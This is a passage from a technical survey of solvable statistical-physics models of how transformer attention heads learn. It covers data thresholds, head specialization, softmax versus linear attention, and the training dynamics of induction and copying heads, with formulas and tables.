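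Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a purely positional baseline, a linear layer that mixes the two tokens the same way in every sentence. The baseline has only four weights, so thousands of sentences are more than enough to find their best values, and its error does not depend on α. At ω = 0.3, those values put about 57% of each token's weight on itself. Below α_c, attention predicts worse than this baseline, probably because weights aligned with p still respond to the tokens' random content, which makes the attention pattern fluctuate.

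The attention layer's error drops noticeably at α_c, but the layer beats the baseline, a four-parameter model, only beyond a second threshold, α_l. In every setting the team tried, α_l was at least as large as α_c. When α_l is larger, the semantic mechanism is already the attention layer's best solution between the two thresholds, but the baseline still predicts better. Someone who watched only for attention to overtake the baseline would then notice the change in mechanism late.

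At d = 1,000, the overlaps and errors of trained networks, averaged over 24 training sets, agreed well with the theory. However, gradient descent started either at p or at the teacher's own weights, which no real learner has. The team also trained networks from random weights, using Adam at α = 2. At d = 100, these runs could end in either the positional or the semantic solution. At larger d, they reached the semantic solution less often than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither.

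Because α_c is an equilibrium threshold, it gives the training set size at which the best solution changes, not a training step. Press accounts nevertheless described the switch as happening during training.

Further experiments, which had no matching calculations, tested how much the result depends on the simplified architecture. The switch moved to larger α when the tokens were correlated and when queries and keys had separate weights. Adding a trainable value matrix, which transforms the information a head copies, left the switch at roughly the same α. The boundary became noisier with two weight vectors instead of one.

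### Finding one informative token

Many attention heads are useful because they find one relevant token and copy information from it. Single-location regression is a solvable version of this task. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied it with one head in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*. Each sequence contains L tokens made of random numbers. The label is the overlap between a hidden vector v and one informative token, which is in a random position. A second hidden vector, k, makes it possible to find this token. In one version of the task, the informative token is shifted along k, and in the other, it is the token with the largest overlap with k. The head has to learn k to find the token and v to read the label from it.

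With unlimited data, a softmax head achieves the lowest possible error, but linear attention, which much theoretical work uses because it is easier to analyze, does not. Linear attention sets each token's weight to 1 plus its score, so uninformative tokens still add noise. The table applies Duranthon and colleagues' formulas to four cases. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Task | Error of linear attention | Error of softmax attention |
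|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, one shifted by 2 standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2 tokens, one shifted by 4 standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 10 tokens, largest overlap counts | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 tokens, largest overlap counts | 0.93 | 0 |

Linear attention also does worse when sequences vary in length, because its weights don't add up to one. These differences limit what one can infer from solvable models with linear attention. Such a model can't pick out one token among 100, so it can't predict when a softmax head will learn to.

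With limited data, the task has a hard phase like the one in the ±1 perceptron. If the labels are noiseless, an ideal learner can determine v exactly once α exceeds 1. It would need as much data even if it already knew which token mattered, because v has d unknown components and each label would then supply one equation. But an algorithm that starts with no information about v and k and improves its estimate step by step needs a larger α. This gap is wider for longer sequences and narrower when the informative token is easier to recognize.

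Even if nothing distinguishes the informative token, v can still be learned. A rough estimate of v predicts the label slightly better from the informative token than from the others, which helps the learner identify that token and improve the estimate. This only works in training, where the labels are available. On a new sequence, the learner can do no better than average over all the tokens.

Duranthon and colleagues also calculated the error of a trained head at finite α. They compared it with simulations on three-token sequences, such as 10,000 sequences in 10,000 dimensions for α = 1. Training from random weights matched the calculation closely when the weight decay was well chosen. Softmax had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested, but it was no longer the best possible method.

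### When two heads divide the work

Catteau and colleagues extended the task to several heads to find out how much data the heads need before they specialize. The label is now the informative token itself, and the network averages the outputs of its heads. Each head has one trainable vector and attends to tokens that have a large overlap with that vector. The simplest version has two heads and two hidden features. Every informative token contains a constant feature, which is the same in all sequences, and a flipping feature, whose sign is positive in half of the sequences and negative in the other half.

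Two identical heads can use the constant feature but not the flipping one. A head aligned with the flipping feature's positive sign attends to the token in half of the sequences and avoids it in the rest. If a second head aligns with the negative sign, one of the two always attends to the token. Suppose there are ten tokens, the flipping feature is very strong, and there is no constant feature. Heads that have learned nothing give each token a tenth of the weight, for an error of 0.45 on Catteau and colleagues' scale. When the heads specialize, one attends to the token while the other spreads its attention over the remaining nine, and the error falls to 0.14.

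The order parameters are the overlap of each head with each feature and the distance between the two heads' vectors. They define three phases.

| Phase | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Distance between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same for both heads | Zero | Zero |
| Different but uninformative | Same for both heads | Zero | Above zero |
| Specialized | Same for both heads | Equal size, opposite signs | Above zero |

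If weight decay is strong enough, only the identical and specialized phases occur. As α grows, the heads first improve together at using the constant feature. At a critical α, their overlaps with the flipping feature split continuously, one becoming positive and the other negative. This is a second-order transition, and both the training and test errors have a kink there. How much the error then improves depends on the relative strength of the two features. Without a flipping feature, there is no transition.

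The team trained networks with d = 2,000 and ten tokens, using ten seeds for each amount of data, and found overlaps and errors that matched the theory. Unlike in Cui and colleagues' model, training reached the predicted solution from random weights, even after the team had removed any chance alignment with the features from those weights. It probably helps that the transition here is continuous, unlike the one in Cui and colleagues' model, so there is no second minimum for training to reach.

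### Heads that differ by fitting noise

With weak weight decay, the heads can become different before they specialize. A training set with a number of sequences comparable to d always contains chance patterns, so some directions pick out the informative tokens in those sequences but not in new ones. Two heads that follow different directions of this kind can fit the training labels better than two identical heads, and weak weight decay penalizes the extra weights only slightly. The heads' vectors move apart, but the difference between them has no overlap with the flipping feature.

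This phase resembles memorization in the committee machines of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, and the same caution applies. Someone who compared only the two heads' attention patterns would underestimate how much data the heads need to specialize.

Fitting noise also delays specialization. The heads align with the flipping feature only when that gives the lowest regularized training loss. If they can already reduce the loss by fitting chance patterns, the specialized solution has to achieve a lower loss than it would need to beat two identical heads, which takes more data. Catteau and colleagues confirmed the intermediate phase in networks with d = 6,000 and a weight decay of 0.065, about a third of the value in the earlier experiment.

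Strong weight decay also delays specialization, because the improvement in fit has to outweigh a larger penalty. In a related version of the task, the threshold becomes proportional to the weight decay when the decay is strong. Heads therefore specialize with the least data at an intermediate weight decay.

### Stronger features first

When features differ in strength, the heads learn them one at a time as the training set grows. Catteau and colleagues studied this using two heads per feature. Their features vary randomly around zero, so no feature is constant and the heads can't find the token without specializing. Below the first threshold, the network recovers nothing, and its test error initially rises with more data because it fits noise. At the first threshold, a pair of heads aligns with the strongest feature, and at each later threshold the network recovers the next strongest. Every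 step is a second-order transition. The network recovers two equally strong features at the same threshold.

An ideal learner can detect a feature of strength ν (the variance of its contribution) when α exceeds 1/ν². The experiments used strengths of 5 and 4 with d = 4,000, so the ideal thresholds are 0.04 and 0.0625, or 160 and 250 sequences. The attention layer needs more data for both features but recovers them in the same order. Trained networks again matched the calculated curves.

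This order resembles the one in the quantization model, in which networks learn frequent skills before rare ones. In that model the order comes from the speed of training, but here it would remain even with unlimited training time, because the best solution leaves out the weaker features when there is too little data. A larger training set would help a network recover them.

Catteau and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a transformer that, like a language model, predicts the next token of a sequence. The sequences were artificial, and each token depended on three groups of earlier positions that differed in importance. They trained separate networks to convergence on datasets of increasing size, with five seeds each. Networks with more data behaved like predictors that use more of the groups. The tokens in this task are correlated, so the cascade does not depend on the solvable model's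 independent random tokens. The team also examined the language model BERT and derived a link between data thresholds and training time in a special limit.

### Stacked layers

Circuits such as the induction head need attention in more than one layer. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data each layer of a stacked attention network needs. The teacher reads two tokens and has two layers with one weight vector each. The first layer mixes the tokens and passes the result to the second, whose attention pattern is the label.

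An estimate with no overlap with the teacher always solves the message-passing equations, because reversing the sign of the weights doesn't change the output. Troiani and colleagues therefore give the algorithm a very weak hint about the true weights and calculate whether its overlap with them grows or fades. The overlap starts to grow at α ≈ 0.14 for the second layer and α ≈ 0.79 for the first, or about 140 and 790 sequences at d = 1,000. At these thresholds the algorithm starts to do better than chance on each layer, but it hasn't fully learned the layer yet. Simulations at d = 1,000 agreed with the theory.

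The second layer is probably learned first because the output depends on it directly, whereas the first layer affects the output only through the second. With three layers, the last layer is again learned first, and the two earlier layers seem to share a threshold. Strong hints about the weights did not improve the final result for two layers, so there is no sign of a hard phase. But as with the simpler networks, gradient descent may need more data than message passing.

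Gradient descent learned the layers in the same order during training. In eight runs with d = 500, it learned the first layer only once it had almost finished learning the second. These runs used α = 15, about 19 times the threshold for the first layer, so they confirm the order but not how much data is needed.

When Troiani and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers on a real task, classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, the order was reversed, and the first layer settled before the second. A real task has no teacher to compare with, so they compared each layer with its own state at the end of training. This shows when the weights stop changing, but not when they become useful. Even so, the solvable model's order doesn't seem to be a general property of layered networks, since the first layer also specialized before the second in the fully connected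 networks of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues. A forecaster can't assume that the parts of a circuit will form in the order that one solvable model predicts.

### What the calculations assume

All four calculations use tokens made of Gaussian random numbers. Apart from the signal that marks an informative token, the tokens in a sequence are independent of one another. Cui and colleagues extended their equations to sequences in which each token has a type, such as noun or verb, and the types can be correlated, but they did not calculate thresholds for that case. The sequences are short, with 2 to 10 tokens in the main comparisons with experiments. The theory keeps their length fixed while d goes to infinity, whereas language models often read contexts with many more tokens than their vectors have components.

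The number of heads is also small and fixed, with two or four in Catteau and colleagues' experiments. Their heads have fixed values, so each head copies a token unchanged and learns only which token to attend to. Duranthon and colleagues' head learns what information to take from a token, but only along one direction. A head in a language model learns both at once, and later layers use its output.

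The calculations for trained networks also assume replica symmetry, meaning that the copies of the student in the replica method are interchangeable. Mathematicians have proved that this holds for many problems whose loss has a single valley, but attention's loss has several. Agreement with simulations supports the assumption in the settings tested. Catteau and colleagues warn that it needs especially careful checking when weight decay is weak, which is also when heads fit noise. Troiani and colleagues' results for an ideal learner are better supported, because they extend theorems proved for simpler networks.

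The rank of the heads may be the most important simplification for predictions about larger models. Each head here has only one or two trainable vectors, so the data it needs grows in proportion to d. The query and key matrices of a real head contain many vectors. *Single-head attention in high dimensions* (Boncoraglio and colleagues, 2026) treats a head whose rank grows with d. The number of weights then grows as d², as in the wide networks of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, and the data requirement probably grows at the same rate. If d were ten times larger, the model would need ten times as many examples under linear growth and a hundred times as many under quadratic growth.

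## Does a copying head form in a jump?

The heads in the previous section had to find hidden directions among d dimensions, so they needed more sequences as d grew. A copying head, which attends to the preceding token in an induction head circuit, only has to tell positions apart. Lavie and colleagues calculate how many training sequences this takes for a head with a full-sized weight matrix as d goes to infinity. The number depends on the sequence length L and the vocabulary size V. With softmax attention, the best solution jumps to copying, but with linear attention it changes gradually.

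### From weights to an attention pattern

In their task, each training example is a sequence of L tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens. At each position after the first, the network has to output the previous token, and at the first position, the last token of the sequence. The network has one layer with one attention head. It represents each token as the sum of a vector for its identity and a vector for its position. The head averages these sums using its attention weights, and an output matrix turns the average into a prediction.

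The calculation assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. Large weights are improbable to begin with, and a larger squared error on the P training sequences makes a setting less probable. A noise level σ² determines how much the error counts. Lavie and colleagues then remove the weights by averaging over them, one group at a time.

1. When the vectors are very long, the similarity of two of them no longer depends on the random weights. It is 2 if the tokens share both identity and position, 1 if they share only one of these, and 0 if they share neither.
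2. Averaging over the attention weights gives each attention pattern a cost, which is high if the pattern requires large weights.
3. Averaging over the output weights gives each pattern a gain, which measures how well a network with that pattern can fit the labels.

Each attention pattern then has a probability proportional to exp(−S), where S is the cost minus the gain, so the pattern with the lowest S is the most probable.

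For L = 25, a pattern still consists of 625 numbers, one for each pair of positions. Lavie and colleagues assume, based on the symmetry of the task, that only two combinations of these numbers matter: uniform attention and copying. Their strengths, c₁ and c₂, are the order parameters. The two combinations accounted for nearly all of the learned attention in trained softmax networks and in linear networks trained with Adam. The team could not derive the coefficients in the cost, so it fitted them numerically to direct computations and checked the result for sequences of 3 to 11 tokens.

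### Linear attention learns to average first

Linear attention here uses the raw score, divided by L, as the attention weight. Reversing the signs of all attention and output weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so S is the same at (c₁, c₂) and (−c₁, −c₂). Near zero, the penalty for uniform attention and the gain from it therefore both grow as the square of c₁. With few sequences the penalty grows faster, and the best solution is to attend to nothing. Once P is large enough for the gain to grow faster, c₁ moves continuously away from zero, a second-order transition. The network then averages over the whole sequence, which gives it the frequency of each token but not its position.

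The linear head of Duranthon and colleagues doesn't have this symmetry because it adds 1 to every score. It therefore averages from the start and needs no transition to uniform attention.

Copying grows later, without a second transition. Uniform attention already puts a little weight on the preceding token, so once c₁ is above zero, a small amount of copying always improves the fit. This tilts the landscape in the direction of c₂, like the term −0.01m in the first section's crossover example. As P increases, copying becomes more favorable and gradually replaces averaging, with c₂ growing from a value that is already nonzero. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler model of two coupled quantities. Without the coupling, each quantity could have its own transition, but any coupling turns the second transition into a crossover.

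For L = 25 and V = 5, Lavie and colleagues calculate that the transition to uniform attention occurs at P ≈ 23 and the crossover to copying at a scale of P ≈ 322. They also write that the first transition occurs at about 100 sequences in the same setting. That figure is a loose reading of their experiment, in which they trained networks on 10, 20, 60 and 100 sequences. Uniform attention is well established at 100, but they report in an appendix that it first appears at about 20, which agrees with the calculation.

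### Why softmax makes the best solution jump

Both kinds of attention can represent copying, so they differ in how the penalty and the gain change as the head learns to copy. Because softmax weights add up to one, a softmax head with equal scores already attends uniformly and has no averaging stage to learn. That leaves one order parameter, which can be written as the attention weight a on the preceding token. This weight is 1/L for uniform attention and 1 for perfect copying.

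To raise a, the head has to give the preceding token a higher score than the others. The required advantage is s = ln((L − 1)a/(1 − a)), and the cost is proportional to s². At the settings of the experiments (L = 25, V = 5, σ² = 30 and equal weight scales), Lavie and colleagues' formula for the landscape becomes

S ∝ 0.96 s² − (0.8P/30) × a² / (a² + (1 − a)²/24 + 6/P)

The first term is the penalty and the second is the gain. The table gives the penalty and the resulting S for three dataset sizes, measured relative to uniform attention.

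| Attention on preceding token | Cost | S at P = 250 | S at P = 280 | S at P = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (uniform) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 19% | 2.87 | 0.28 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 30% | 5.22 | 0.92 | 0.32 | −0.09 |

With 250 sequences, the lowest point is close to uniform attention. With 280, there are two valleys, one near 6% and a slightly deeper one near 19%, separated by a hill at about 10%. The best solution has jumped from the first valley to the second, so the transition is first-order. With 300, the first valley has almost disappeared.

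The two valleys arise because attention is an exponential function of the score. At first, a higher score mostly adds to the penalty, since the preceding token still gets only a small share of the attention. Further increases raise that share faster and faster, until the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty. Eventually the fit can't improve much more, and the penalty outweighs the improvement again. In a linear head, attention is proportional to the score, so this acceleration doesn't occur.

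Copying is still imperfect after the jump. By the same formula, the preceding token gets only about 36% of the attention with 800 sequences. That can be enough for a good prediction, because the output matrix can amplify the preceding token's contribution, while the other 24 tokens share the remaining attention evenly and add mostly background. A test that counts a copying head as formed only once this weight passes 50% would therefore miss the transition.

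Lavie and colleagues conclude that nothing observable beforehand can predict such a jump, but *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports signals that preceded induction in small training runs.

How much softmax and linear attention differ depends on the task. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that the two become more alike as the prompt gets longer when the task is to predict a number from many examples in the prompt. That task can use an average over many tokens, whereas a copying head has to pick out a single token, so its attention score for that token has to grow with the length of the sequence.

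### How the threshold grows with sequence length

To get a formula for the softmax threshold, Lavie and colleagues compare uniform attention with a solution that puts a weight of roughly 1/√L on the preceding token. For long sequences, this takes a score advantage of about ½ ln L, so the cost is about ¼ ln²L. Let g_A and g_O be the scales of the attention and output weights, and let x = P/σ², which is the number of sequences per unit of noise. Copying becomes the better solution when the gain equals the cost:

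((V − 1)/V) × g_O x² / (2g_O x + V) = ln²L / (4g_A)

This is a quadratic equation in x, and its positive solution gives the threshold

P* = (σ²/4g_A) × (V/(V − 1)) × ln²L × (1 + √(1 + (4(V − 1)/ln²L) × (g_A/g_O)))

The ratio of the two weight scales goes under the square root and equals 1 if the scales are equal. With σ² = 30, V = 5 and L = 25, ln²L is 10.4, the square root is 1.60 and the threshold is 252 sequences.

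Lavie and colleagues hold σ²/L fixed, so doubling the sequence length L to 50 also doubles the noise σ² to 60. This raises ln²L to 15.3, lowers the root to 1.43, and raises the threshold to 697, about 2.8 times its previous value. If σ² stayed at 30, the threshold would rise only 1.4 times, to 349. Forecasting the threshold from sequence length therefore requires specifying how the noise changes with length.

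For long sequences with σ²/L fixed, the point at which linear attention transitions to averaging grows as V², the point at which it crosses over to copying grows as L^(3/2) V^(1/2), and the softmax threshold grows as L ln²L. The table uses the full formulas with V = 5 and σ²/L = 1.2.

| Sequence length L | Linear: averaging begins | Linear: crossover to copying | Softmax: jump to copying |
|---|---|---|---|
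| 25 | 23 | 322 | 252 |
| 50 | 26 | 930 | 697 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,660 | 1,850 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 84,800 | 38,600 |

The threshold for averaging barely depends on the length. Softmax needs fewer sequences than linear attention to copy, because its penalty grows with the logarithm of the length, while a linear head must produce the larger weight directly. For L = 1,000, the formulas give a saving of only a factor of 2.2. Lavie and colleagues describe the saving as a factor of order √(LV), which is about 71 at that length, but this leaves out the logarithm and the constants.

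The simple form L ln²L also leaves out the vocabulary size V. This is justified only if ln²L is much larger than 4(V − 1), but even in the experiments ln²L is 10.4 and 4(V − 1) is 16. The condition also fails at any realistic context length for a language model with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary.

An earlier paper, *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024), treats transformers in the kernel regime, where the network's internal features do not change during training. It derives a lower bound on the data needed to learn a copying head. The bound appears to be of order L × V, where L is the context length and V is the vocabulary size, which is about half a billion for a context of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 65,536. The thresholds of Lavie and colleagues grow more slowly with the vocabulary, at least for copying, which suggests that a network needs less data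 when it adapts its features to the task.

### Tests with Adam and Langevin sampling

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences, using vectors with 10,000 components. They trained each network with Adam, then continued with Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. If it runs long enough, it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its calculated probability.

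In the softmax networks, the copying order parameter jumped and the loss dropped abruptly near 300 sequences. The closed formula gives 252 for this setting, and the full landscape, a more exact calculation, gives about 280, which is closer to the experiment. In the linear networks, uniform attention appeared early and produced a plateau in the loss. Beyond about 400 sequences, uniform attention declined while copying increased smoothly. When the team varied L and V, the drops in loss followed the calculated boundaries. Unlike the models of skill learning, the theory had no constant to fit to these results.

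The agreement with Adam is weaker evidence that training finds the best solution. For linear attention, the test losses of the Adam runs fell into two groups, and Lavie and colleagues kept only the lower-loss group. They chose runs by loss, not by agreement with the predicted order parameters, but a forecaster would still need to know how often training ends in the higher-loss group. With softmax, every run reached the best solution.

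The dataset sizes tested the softmax result only weakly, however. The landscape has both a valley near uniform attention and a deeper copying valley only between roughly 280 and 300 sequences, so this is where training could get stuck even though copying is already better. The nearest sizes in the experiment were 275, where near-uniform attention is still slightly better, and 300, where hardly any hill remains between the valleys. Trials at 285 or 290 could show whether Adam switches at the equilibrium threshold or only when the valley near uniform attention disappears. These two points are so close at these settings that the difference would hardly matter in practice, but the interval could be wider in other networks.

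Langevin sampling provides only partly independent support, because each run started from the solution that Adam had found. Near a first-order transition, a short run may stay in the minimum where it started, so it can't confirm that this minimum is the better one. For linear attention, the samples fluctuated most between 300 and 600 sequences, where the two assumed combinations accounted for more than 80% of the attention pattern but not all of it.

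### One layer, supervised targets and strong noise

All three thresholds are proportional to σ². In training without added noise, σ² corresponds to the strength of weight decay on the attention and output weights, so doubling the decay would double the number of sequences needed. Catteau and colleagues found the same proportionality for specialization under strong weight decay. A threshold of 300 sequences therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task.

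The proportionality can't hold for very weak decay, since reducing the decay 300-fold would put the softmax threshold below one sequence. The calculation replaces the training set with P times the average over all possible sequences. This substitution is accurate only when σ² is large compared with the squared error. It also removes the difference between training and test performance, so the theory can't describe a phase in which a head fits chance patterns, like the one that delayed specialization in the previous section.

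Lavie and colleagues give the network the correct preceding token as its target at every position, which rewards copying directly and makes the task easier than the one a language model faces. In an induction head circuit, the copied information becomes useful when a head in a later layer reads it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the circuit into five steps, from attending to the previous token to producing the output, and attributes its abrupt formation to interactions among three groups of these steps. The one-layer result shows that attention can produce a jump without such interactions, but it can't show which cause dominates when both are present. Lavie and colleagues extend their equations to several layers but don't calculate thresholds for that case, and they leave open whether the transition would still be a jump.

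Their tokens are also independent and equally common, and the head can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In real text, neighboring tokens are correlated and some tokens are far more common than others, which could change the amount of data needed or the type of transition.

The jump is an equilibrium prediction, so it gives the amount of data at which a copying head forms, not the training step. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds that attention to the previous token forms sharply during training in two Pythia models, which resembles the softmax result. But a head could appear suddenly in such a run either because the data have just begun to favor it or because gradient descent has just found a solution that was already best much earlier. Muşat and colleagues' simplified linear transformer passes through the same stages of averaging and copying during training, even though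 Lavie and colleagues' linear head has no jump to copying.

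## When in training do induction heads form in the solvable models?

Muşat and colleagues calculated when gradient descent forms an induction head in a small transformer. Each training sequence lists N item-label pairs, then repeats one item, and the network has to output that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorizing pairs doesn't help.

The network has two attention layers with one softmax head each, followed by an output matrix. Each layer appends the information it retrieves to the token's vector instead of adding it, so the retrieved information stays separate from the original vector. Every item carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer can find the item that belongs to each label by learning this swap.

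### Nineteen numbers instead of thousands

If the item and position vectors have D components each, the network has 28D² weights, or 280,000 for D = 100. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes only 19 independent combinations of these weights, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences, as if data were unlimited, and that the data are isotropic. Isotropic means that rotating all items and labels together, or all position vectors, leaves the data equally probable.

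Let G be the average gradient for a block of weights that compares items with items. Rotating the data by a matrix E turns G into EGEᵀ. But the rotated data are as probable as the original, so the average gradient doesn't change and EGEᵀ = G. This holds for every rotation or reflection, and two simple ones are enough to determine the form of G.

1. Flipping the sign of one coordinate reverses every entry of G that links it to another coordinate. Since G can't change, these entries must be zero.
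2. Exchanging two coordinates exchanges their entries on the diagonal of G, so all diagonal entries must be equal.

The block is therefore a single number times the identity matrix. Blocks that compare positions can have a second number, for the swap of the two halves. In total, there are 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. The weights start at zero, which fits this form, and every gradient step preserves it. Unlike most of the order parameters in earlier sections, these numbers describe the network exactly at any size.

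Two papers apply similar arguments to other tasks. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers finding the nearest examples in a prompt, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) covers a wider class of tasks in which the associations between tokens are interchangeable. Words in real text are not interchangeable in this way, so the proofs don't apply to a language model.

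When Muşat and colleagues trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the final weights had the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers had become large. One makes each label in the first layer attend to its item, which is the copying step. Another makes the repeated item in the second layer attend to the label that retrieved the same item. The third makes the output matrix return the label that the second layer found. Together they form an induction head. When the team trained only these three numbers, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

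In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) had already described an induction head with three corresponding parameters, but wrote the attention scores in by hand. Muşat and colleagues explain how gradient descent arrives at them.

### Output first, copying last

Muşat and colleagues also proved when each part emerges in the three-number version, counting a number as emerged once it exceeds 1/2. The output number always emerges first, after a time proportional to N. The second-layer number emerges next and the first-layer number last, both after times proportional to N². This is because each part depends on a signal that the untrained parts weaken.

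1. At the start, both layers simply average over the context. This average contains the correct label with a weight of about 1/N, so using it lowers the loss a little. The output number grows at a rate proportional to 1/N.
2. Once the output matrix uses the retrieved labels, attending to the correct one helps. The second layer can recognize that label only by the item it has retrieved, and the untrained first layer retrieves this item with a weight of only about 1/N. The second-layer number therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/N².
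3. With the other two parts in place, copying lowers the loss a lot, and the first layer learns it quickly.

The second step works because tokens attend only to earlier tokens. A label averages over fewer tokens than later labels do, so it retrieves its own item more strongly than later labels retrieve that item. The second layer can use this small difference before the first layer has learned anything.

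Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time the output number takes to emerge and quadruples the time the whole circuit takes. In simulations at different context lengths, the emergence times approached the calculated quadratic curve.

The proof also assumes that all item, label and position vectors are exactly perpendicular, which requires D to be at least 2N, and that the repeated item is always the last one in the list. The network still needs an induction head in that case, because the position vectors are random and don't indicate which pair is last. The weights start at zero and each step averages over all data, so every run is identical and the theorem can't predict differences between seeds.

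The copying head forms last here partly because the task gives it no other use. In real text, the preceding token also helps predict the next one directly, so a copying head could form earlier. But the order in which the two attention layers learn agrees with Troiani and colleagues' solvable model, where the second layer also learned before the first.

### From an amount of data to a training time

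Catteau and colleagues derived a direct connection between equilibrium and dynamical predictions. It applies to their single layer of attention heads, for which they had calculated how much data specialization requires. They use the version of the task in which every feature varies randomly around zero. Heads that have learned nothing are then at a saddle of the loss. Let m be the heads' overlap with the strongest feature, measured in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Near the saddle, the average loss is

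constant − (C/2) m²

where the curvature C measures how sharply the loss bends downward.

In one-pass training, m grows exponentially, as on Saad and Solla's plateau. It is proportional to e^(Cτ), where τ is a measure of training time proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. If the components of the initial weights have a typical size η, the initial overlap is about η/√D. The time to reach a small fixed overlap ε is then

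τ = (1/C) × [ln(√D/η) + ln ε − ln|z|]

where z is a random number of order 1 that differs between runs. As D grows and η shrinks, the first term in the brackets dominates. Dividing τ by ln(√D/η) gives the rescaled specialization time, which approaches 1/C.

Now suppose the heads train to convergence on a fixed set of αD sequences with weight decay λ. Near m = 0, the training objective is α times the average loss plus a penalty of λm²/2, which adds up to

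constant + ½(λ − αC) m²

The heads stay at m = 0 until α exceeds λ/C, when they specialize, so the critical value of the rescaled ratio α/λ is also 1/C. The same curvature drives specialization in both cases, amplifying a tiny initial overlap in one-pass training and overcoming weight decay with a fixed training set.

For example, let C = 0.5 and D = 10,000. The table shows the specialization time for two initial scales, keeping only the logarithm of √D/η.

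| Initial scale η | √D/η | ln(√D/η) | Specialization time τ | Rescaled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 2 |

Making the initial weights 100 times smaller makes the wait only 50% longer, whereas halving C would double it. The critical α is 2λ for both initial scales, so with λ = 3 it is 6, or 60,000 sequences.

The terms left out of the table matter at realistic sizes. If we count specialization from an overlap of ε = 0.1, the two times fall to 13.8 and 23.0, and the rescaled times to 1.5 and 1.7. The random initial overlap can also delay specialization, by at least 4.6 units of τ in the about one run in twelve where |z| is below 0.1. These corrections shrink relative to the total wait as η decreases, but only logarithmically.

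The rescaled quantities are exactly equal only in the limit where D goes to infinity first and then η goes to zero. The one-pass run must also use no weight decay and very small steps. For the fixed training set, λ (the weight decay) and α must both be large, so that the heads don't fit chance patterns in the data. The derivation covers only the first feature that the heads learn. Catteau and colleagues tested the equality with one feature, two heads, D = 5,000, η = 0.001 and λ = 3, which is fifteen times the weight decay in their main experiments. Specialization occurred close to 1/C on both scales. Under other conditions, they expect the two values to differ but the underlying mechanism to remain the same.

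Even when the equality holds, the one-pass run uses far more sequences than the critical training set contains, because its small steps require a ratio of batch size to learning rate much larger than D. The calculation finds the point at which the starting solution stops being a minimum. For a second-order transition, this point is the equilibrium threshold. At a first-order transition, such as the softmax head's jump to copying, the equilibrium threshold comes earlier and can't be found from the curvature at the starting solution.

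The result doesn't carry over directly to Muşat and colleagues' induction head either. When all the weights in their model are zero, the loss already has a nonzero slope with respect to the output number, so training doesn't start at a saddle.

### Heads that specialize in stages

Catteau and colleagues took the training dynamics from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), which reduced one-pass training of these heads to closed equations for a few overlaps. One example in that paper has two heads, D = 10,000 and sequences of ten tokens, with a constant and a flipping feature. Both heads began to align with the constant feature at about τ = 1. They diverged along the flipping feature only at about τ = 10, after a plateau during which their overlap with it stayed near zero.

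The time to learn the constant feature doesn't depend on D, while the time to specialize grows as log D. At an initial scale of 1, increasing D from 10,000 to a million would make specialization take about 50% longer. To match a particular simulation, Sagitova and colleagues had to start their equations from that run's actual initial overlaps. They conjecture, from a heuristic argument and simulations, that the rescaled time becomes the same for all runs as D grows. By Catteau and colleagues' formula, though, the spread in τ does not shrink, but only becomes small compared with the total time to specialize.

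When the features differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first. The curvature along a feature is proportional to its variance, so a feature with four times the variance initially grows four times as fast. The heads then move from one saddle to the next as they learn weaker features. How they divide the features depends on the initial weights. In one example, eight heads at first split unevenly between the two signs of a feature, and some later switched from one sign to the other.

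In *Training dynamics of in-context learning in linear attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence in a network that infers a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. According to Sagitova and colleagues, the network's heads align one after another with the main directions in which the inputs vary, and the transitions become sharp when the initial weights are small. Each head in the linear model learns one direction, while softmax heads learn combinations of features. With two features, different softmax heads learn the four possible combinations of signs.

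### Why attention tends to learn late

Only attention trains in Sagitova and colleagues' model, but in most networks other weights have to process what attention retrieves. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) calculated how attention and these other weights interact. Their network reads L random tokens of dimension d and has to output a fixed linear function of the last token, so it must learn both this function and where to attend.

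Let w measure how far the output weights have aligned with the correct function. When learning is complete, w = √d. Let s be the advantage of the last token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

dw/dt = (1 + s) / (L√d)

ds/dt = w / (L√d)

The output weights w start learning immediately, because uniform attention already includes a little of the last token. Attention can't improve until w has grown, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the output weights can make use of it. After that, each speeds up the other. For L = 512 and d = 64, these equations imply that at t = 4,096 the output weights have reached about 15% of their final value, while attention to the last token has risen only from 0.20% to 0.34%.

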